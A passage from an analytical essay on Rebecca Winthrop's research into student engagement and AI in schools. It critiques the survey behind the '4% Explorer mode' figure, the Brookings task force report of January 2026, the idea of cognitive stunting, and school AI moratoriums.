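These were not the parents of the students surveyed, so the figures cannot show that any particular parent was wrong. The two groups may also have had different schools in mind. Transcend's *About the Demographics of our Sample*, which covers a later but overlapping set of responses, says that the vast majority of participants were in schools or programmes that partnered with Transcend. The researchers weighted the answers to match the national mix of grade, gender, family income and race, but weighting cannot correct for whatever leads a school to seek Transcend's help. The report's description of both surveys as "nationally representative" is therefore too strong. Still, a difference between schools would probably have shown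 up in third grade too, where parents and children nearly agreed about learning, so it is unlikely to explain most of the gap among teenagers.

The answers about learning are also only impressions, like those Winthrop collected in refugee camps. A tenth-grader who says she isn't learning much may be bored by a course that is teaching her a lot.

### The 4% in Explorer mode

The most quoted figure from this research is that 4% of middle and high school students are in Explorer mode. It comes from the student survey, which did not measure engagement directly. The researchers averaged each student's answers about school and sorted the averages into bands, each of which they judged likely to encourage one of the modes.

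| Average score | Experiences likely to support | Grades 3–12 | Grades 6–8 | Grades 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2.5 | Resister mode | 12% | 13% | 16% |
| 2.6–3.5 | Passenger mode | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| 3.6–4.4 | Achiever mode | 38% | 34% | 30% |
| 4.5 and above | Explorer mode | 7% | 4% | 4% |

The 4% is the share of students who reported a school experience that would probably support exploring, but nobody observed how those students learned.

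Sorting pupils by a simple average also loses the distinction the modes depend on, because the grid has two axes and the average has only one, from bad experiences to good ones. Only four of the 30 questions came under the survey's heading of self-direction, which covers choice and having a say. A pupil who disagreed with all four and strongly agreed with everything else would average 4.6 and count towards Explorer mode, while one who agreed, but not strongly, with every statement would average 4 and count towards Achiever mode, despite reporting more self-direction. The cut-off of 4.5 was also a judgement, made because hardly anyone strongly agrees with everything. The survey is good evidence that few teenagers are enthusiastic about school, but the 4% figure means little. The survey also doesn't support the book's claim that close to half of them mainly operate as Passengers, because a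 neutral average can come from a mixture of very good and very bad experiences.

In the 2026 interview *We're Raising the First AI Generation. They're Pushing Back*, Allison told Winthrop that learners spend only 4% of their time in Explorer mode, and asked what a healthy percentage would be. The 4% is a share of students, but Winthrop did not point this out. She replied that she had never thought about it as a percentage of the school day and that there is a time and place for each mode, then said she would "love to see" middle and high school students spend 50–60% of their time exploring. This was an improvised wish, and she cited no study for it. Comparing it with the 4% wrongly suggests that schools need about thirteen times as much exploring, because the survey contains no figure for time.

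### Whether engagement improves results

Anderson and Winthrop write that greater engagement "leads to" better attendance, higher grades, less depression and several other benefits. Much of the evidence for such claims is correlational. In Transcend's *The Relationship Between Student Experiences and Outcomes* (2025), for example, students who reported better experiences also had higher grades and attendance and fewer suspensions. Good experiences may well help, but it is just as plausible that students enjoy school more when they are doing well.

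Reeve's work is stronger because he and his colleagues have run at least 35 randomised trials across 18 countries. In these trials, teachers learned to offer manageable choices, explain the reason for an assignment or ask what students were curious about. Anderson says that students performed and felt better in all of them. This is good evidence for giving students some say in ordinary lessons, which is most of what the book asks of teachers. The trials did not test the four modes or a timetable in which students explore for half the day.

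Meskill (2026), a teacher who reviewed the book on his blog, asks how anyone can tailor lessons to the interests of 25 or 30 students. Winthrop suggests only two to five options for homework or study topics, which is a reasonable answer because a teacher can offer three essay questions to a class of any size. Meskill also doubts that many students have a passion to build on, and finds it unrealistic that almost every disengaged student in the book has one. This may be because the authors chose stories of students who recovered. Winthrop and her co-authors want schools to help students find an interest through clubs and activities, and they criticise rules that bar students with low grades from sports teams.

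His more basic complaint is that the book plays down knowledge in favour of skills and "learning how to learn". Anderson and Winthrop deny that they want lower standards. In *Giving Kids Some Autonomy Has Surprising Results* (The New York Times, 2025), they write that agency does not mean letting children do whatever they want, and that adults should assess their progress and correct their course. Winthrop told Allison that students in Explorer mode would still master content. They would learn Pythagoras's theorem because a project required it, then teach it to a teammate and practise it in other contexts. That might work well for one theorem, but a mathematics course has hundreds of such topics. Many of them make sense only in order, and projects rarely need them in that order.

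## How she came to write about AI in schools

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a colleague of Winthrop's at the Center welcomed the chatbot. Hirsh-Pasek and Blinkoff (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT* that it could be "a friend to the classroom" if schools used it in the right way. Winthrop dates her close study of AI to September 2024, when the Center launched its Global Task Force on AI in Education during the UN General Assembly in New York. Brookings describes the members as education leaders and AI experts from governments, international bodies, teachers' organisations, business, and student and family networks.

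Brookings' *The world needs a 'premortem' on generative AI* (October 2024) recalls how excitement about the iPhone overshadowed early worries about distraction. With that in mind, the Center did not want to wait five to ten years to find out what had gone wrong with generative AI. Winthrop later said, in the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*, that people who worked with children already knew social comparison can harm adolescents, but had no say when companies introduced social media.

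In 2024 the Center was still fairly hopeful about AI, writing of its "incredible potential" for education. Its most detailed concern was about the point at which teachers would stop knowing their pupils if software planned the lessons and marked the work. It spent a single sentence on the same question about children's own thinking, which had become Winthrop's main subject by 2026.

Winthrop also wrote about AI in schools for the New York Times. She refers readers to her essay of 11 September 2025 for what students told her about getting Snapchat's My AI and Meta AI to do their homework. In 2026 she wrote another, on creative thinking and writing. She told Allison that AI improved most high school writers' prose but made their essays very similar to one another. That June she discussed a Georgetown University study of the subject in PBS's *AI in the Classroom* (2026).

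### Why students hand over the work

*The Disengaged Teen* gave Winthrop an explanation of why students would use AI this way. Schools mostly reward finished work. Before ChatGPT, a student usually had to do some thinking to produce even a lazy essay. A chatbot removes that requirement, so a student who only wants to complete the task has no reason to think about it.

Winthrop applied this to the four modes in *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2026), a June Brookings discussion with Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills. Students in Passenger mode will copy and paste. Those in Achiever mode often end up doing the same for the grade, and some were copying from friends long before ChatGPT. A child in Explorer mode who has just learned about tornadoes uses technology to find out more about them.

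This prediction is plausible, but Winthrop gave no figures for how students in each mode use AI, and one of her interviews complicates it. A first-year student at an Ivy League university told Winthrop she was proud of her C in a hard course because she had done the work, while classmates were using AI and getting As. The student was not sure how long she could keep this up, since she wanted to go to graduate school. She already cared about learning, and making students more engaged would not have solved her problem, because her classmates would still have had better grades.

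### The report of January 2026

Mary Burns, Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim wrote the task force's report, which the Center published on 14 January 2026. The method was a premortem, in which participants suppose that it is 2035 and AI in education has failed. They list possible causes, group them, pick the most serious and work out what someone could do about them now.

According to Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world*, the researchers consulted more than 500 people from 50 countries. They also ran a Delphi panel, in which experts give their judgement in repeated rounds. The consultations and the review of studies ended in October 2025, so the report contains no evidence on the AI tools and school programmes of 2026.

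The authors concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits". They argue that the risks threaten things a child needs before any benefit is possible, rather than adding up gains and losses. A pupil who cannot think independently, or does not trust the teacher, will get little from even an excellent AI tutor. This argument is persuasive if the damage is real and common, but the premortem cannot establish that, because people who are asked to imagine a failure will come up with risks for any technology.

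The case for AI's benefits is strongest for tools with a small, well-defined task. Winthrop cites a rigorous study of a mathematics tutor using Google's Gemini, which helped pupils in short sessions. One American study estimated that teachers who use AI save nearly six hours a week, according to Slashdot's *The Risks of AI in Schools Outweigh the Benefits, Report Says*. Winthrop describes such savings as teachers' own estimates. She also sees promise in assistive technology for pupils with dyslexia and other learning differences.

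The most direct evidence of risk is about trust. Winthrop says half of American teachers do not trust that students' work is their own, and half of students suspect their teachers of using AI to prepare lessons and grade assignments. This distrust worried her more than any other risk in the report. Surveys are a reasonable way to measure it because it is an attitude.

They are a much poorer way to measure thinking. The report describes a loop in which students hand work to AI, get better grades for less effort, become more dependent and think less well. But it presents this loop as what "study participants view as a straightforward progression". Teachers and students may well be right about it, but the researchers did not measure it. A review of 400 studies doesn't settle the matter either, since most research on AI in schools is weak. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports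 a review of more than 800 studies that found only 20 high-quality causal studies of learning outcomes.

The 12 recommendations come under three headings:

| Heading | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prosper | Change what students do in school; design AI tools with teachers, students and parents; use tools that "teach, not tell"; study children's development in a world with AI |
| Prepare | Teach students and adults what AI is; train teachers; set out a vision for ethical use; find new ways to pay for access |
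| Protect | Stop designing platforms to be addictive; regulate educational AI; buy technology that protects privacy and safety; help families manage AI at home |

The most practical advice is for teachers. "AI-aware" teaching avoids assignments that a chatbot can easily complete, "AI-assisted" teaching uses AI for a chosen purpose, such as feedback on a draft, and "AI-resistant" teaching has students do some work without AI. A history teacher could replace a take-home essay with a classroom debate in which students switch sides halfway through.

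### Penuel's criticism

William Penuel, an education professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, reviewed the report in March 2026, and a journal reprinted the review in April. In his *NEPC Review* (2026), Penuel praises the report's breadth but criticizes its authors for not systematically weighing their evidence by type or quality and for not making clear who should carry out the 12 recommendations.

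Brookings' *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, marked March 2026, deals with the second complaint, whether or not the Center wrote it in reply. It lists eight groups, from governments to students, and gives them leading or supporting roles in each recommendation. This helps only up to a point. All eight groups have a role in the first recommendation, on changing what students do in school, but a ministry would still not know what to do first or what it would cost. The document's table ends by encouraging everyone to choose at least one recommendation.

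Penuel's complaint about the evidence is more serious, and a table of roles cannot resolve it. Readers of the report need to know which risks rest on experiments and which on interviews. Without that, they can draw very different policies from it. CoSN, an association for school technology staff, treated the risks in *From Risk to Readiness* as a reason for schools to get more involved with AI rather than ban it, while Winthrop was defending bans by September.

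### Narrow and wide use

Winthrop sorts good uses of AI from bad mainly by a distinction between narrow and wide use, which she takes from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for safer technology. Narrow use means a tool built for one educational purpose, ideally with vetted content and as part of good teaching. Wide use means open-ended conversation with general-purpose chatbots and AI companions. She points out that a teacher who wants to simplify a text for weaker readers does not need a model trained on everything on the internet.

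Many products fall between the two. Suppose a biology textbook comes with a chatbot that runs on the same kind of model as ChatGPT. A student who doesn't understand the page on photosynthesis can ask it for another explanation, and Winthrop includes this sort of tool among the specific educational uses in her essay for *Democracy*. But the student could also paste in the homework question and ask for a full answer. If the chatbot gives him one, he has used a narrow product to avoid thinking, which is what she fears from wide use. The chatbot is also close to being a companion if it will discuss his weekend for an hour.

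So the underlying model does not settle the question, and Winthrop's own remarks conflict. She told Allison that anything drawing on "the entirety of the Internet" is unsafe for children, which would exclude the Gemini tutor she praises and, it seems, the textbook chatbot. Her examples make more sense if the test is what the tool lets a student do: whether it keeps to the subject, asks for an attempt before helping, and lets the teacher see the conversation. A school district writing the distinction into its contracts would have to spell out those conditions.

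Even careful restrictions may not be enough. Estonia gave students in grades 11 and 12 a secure version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had developed with Estonian education experts to support reasoning instead of just giving answers. Winthrop reported the first year's results in Brookings' *3 reasons why 'going slow to go fast' is the right approach* (2026). Teachers saved an average of 1.8 hours a week on administration, and 44% said the tool helped them move from delivering knowledge towards teaching critical thinking. But 73.4% agreed that students can produce high-quality work but "cannot explain the underlying reasoning". Students were lukewarm about the tool, and many said they now asked AI before a teacher.

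Winthrop deserves credit for publicising results that are awkward for her distinction. They show that a country can follow most of her advice on design and still have teachers who think students are not doing the reasoning. They do not establish that the Estonian tool caused the problem, because the figures have no comparison group and students could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home.

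### Cognitive stunting

The report used the terms "cognitive offloading" and "cognitive decline" because participants used them. Winthrop came to think that both were wrong for children. In Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (May 2026), she explains that people have always offloaded work to tools, as she does when she shops for groceries instead of foraging. Decline usually means losing an ability with age. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, she had proposed the term "cognitive stunting" for when a child never develops a skill because AI did the work.

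A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract has summarised many herself, so she can check the result and do without the chatbot if she must. A 12-year-old who gets every summary from a chatbot misses that practice and may never learn to pick out the main point of a text, and then cannot tell whether the summary is any good. A child who can already summarise well and uses AI for a dull worksheet is closer to the lawyer, because she is delegating something she knows how to do.

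When the host of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast asked whether the worry about AI in schools was the old panic about calculators again, Winthrop replied that calculators took over only arithmetic, a small part of mathematics, and that teachers still taught children to do sums first. A chatbot can also write English essays and computer programs. This is a good explanation of why chatbots could do more damage than calculators, but it doesn't show whether that damage is happening.

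Direct evidence of stunting would require following children over several years, comparing their thinking with age norms, and separating the effect of AI from other influences. The studies Winthrop cites are less direct. In one, people who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores, especially if they were young, but weaker thinkers may simply rely on AI more. In another, people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without it. This is roughly what one would expect when a machine does part of the writing, and it does not show that anyone lost the ability to write. Teachers also describe students who cannot remember the content of work they have just handed in. Those students learned little from that assignment, which is worrying if it happens every week, but it does not measure how they are developing.

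In her essay, Winthrop is properly cautious about this. She poses cognitive stunting as a question and suggests that Congress explore measuring it, perhaps with the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests with norms for each age, or through an existing study that follows more than 10,000 American adolescents. Physical stunting has a simple measure, height for age, and she asks whether thinking could have an equivalent. In interviews she is less careful. She told Allison that cognitive stunting was "already in full swing", which nobody can know until there is a way to measure it.

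### Winthrop and Schleicher

In their June discussion, Winthrop said that she and Schleicher had reached "very similar conclusions", and they mostly had. Schleicher had not seen much good come from general-purpose AI tools in schools, and preferred ones designed for teaching. He described a primary class he visited in Shanghai in 2018 where children practised calligraphy with ink while scanners in their desks gave them and their teacher immediate feedback. Winthrop loved the example. But the OECD took part in her task force, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

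Schleicher's best evidence came from two experiments. Students who wrote essays with an AI tool produced better essays, but 80% could not remember what they had written about. Students who used AI only to research different viewpoints, then wrote the essay themselves, learned more and also produced better essays. He concluded that AI has separated performing a task from learning, and that schools should plan for the learning. This supports Winthrop's worry about students who only want to finish. It also weakens the case for any simple rule against chatbots, because the results depended on the stage at which students used the tool.

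They differed more over who should be responsible for protecting students. Schleicher puts human skills, such as thinking for oneself and making ethical decisions, at the centre of AI literacy because people tend to give up autonomy for convenience. Winthrop would like to abolish the idea of "responsible AI use" by students. She thinks it is unfair to give children a product that may harm them and then blame them for using it badly, and she wants companies to build in the protections.

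Her gloomier verdict probably also reflects what she chose to study. Schleicher talked mainly about school systems, including uses that students hardly notice, such as Chinese software that gives teachers feedback on their lessons. Winthrop's task force also looked at children's lives outside school, where much of the unsupervised use of AI takes place.

### Her proposals during 2026

Winthrop told Allison that the report's policy on wide use amounted to denying anyone under 18 access to AI friends, chatbots or companions. Taken literally, this would forbid the textbook chatbot, so she presumably means general-purpose ones. Schools could not enforce the policy alone because, as she notes in *Democracy*, children can invent a date of birth and also encounter AI through their social media accounts. The proposal therefore depends on companies and legislators, which fits her view that students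 should not carry the burden.

In the same interview, she said she had changed her mind about the "dosage" of AI that different tasks need. She had become "a bit obsessed" with small language models, including ones that run on a desktop computer and need less data and power. These would also address one of the students' complaints, since many are angry about AI's effect on the climate. Small models would make narrow tools cheaper and easier to control, but narrow tools, such as Algebrator, the problem-solving program in her leapfrogging catalogue, do not necessarily make pupils think.

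In August she turned to students' role in these decisions. In a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation that Allison quotes, the share of Gen Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year. Brookings' *Enhancing student agency through school AI councils* (2026) proposes a council in every school to test products, help teachers find assignments that AI can complete, lead discussions with other students, help write school policy and comment on contracts. Students at Study Hall School in Lucknow, India, have already researched AI's risks and written guidelines. In Austin, Texas, a high school junior and other students have proposed a 12-member council to their district. Winthrop warns that a council without real influence would be tokenistic, and that poorer schools tend to let students decide only minor matters, such as dances. The proposal applies her work on agency to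 AI, but she offers no results yet from a working council.

The following month she backed the moratoriums that New York City and Los Angeles had just adopted, which stop students from using AI in public schools for a year. She borrowed the phrase "slow down to go fast" from a school district leader who had audited screen time and teaching before introducing new tools. New York's rules, like Utah's new law, still let teachers use AI for much of their work and make exceptions for assistive technology, computer science courses and students learning English. New York's draft guidance had drawn about 6,500 public comments, and Winthrop also backed the pause because she doubts that schools can introduce AI successfully against parents' wishes. That is a good reason to pause, but a city will learn little about AI in that year unless someone uses the time to test which tools work.

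In her *Democracy* essay that autumn, Winthrop argued that schools were distracted by cheating. They had bought plagiarism checkers and rewritten their academic integrity rules, but she thought the more important question was how AI was affecting children's learning and development. She had already complained in June that trying to catch cheats was turning teachers into police.

The last proposals of the year were about the design of schools. On 30 November Brookings published *Redesigning California's education systems for an AI world* (2026), which sets out four "moves" and treats the redesign of secondary schools as essential. The Center scheduled a public discussion, *Preparing young people for an AI-driven future* (2026), for the next day. LAist then ran an EdSource story, apparently on the same report, titled *California must redefine college, career readiness in age of AI, report says*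 (2026). It describes a recommendation that California change its requirements for college and career readiness to suit a workforce reshaped by AI. That would take far longer than a one-year moratorium, and New York and Los Angeles will probably have to decide what to allow back into classrooms well before any state has finished rewriting its requirements.
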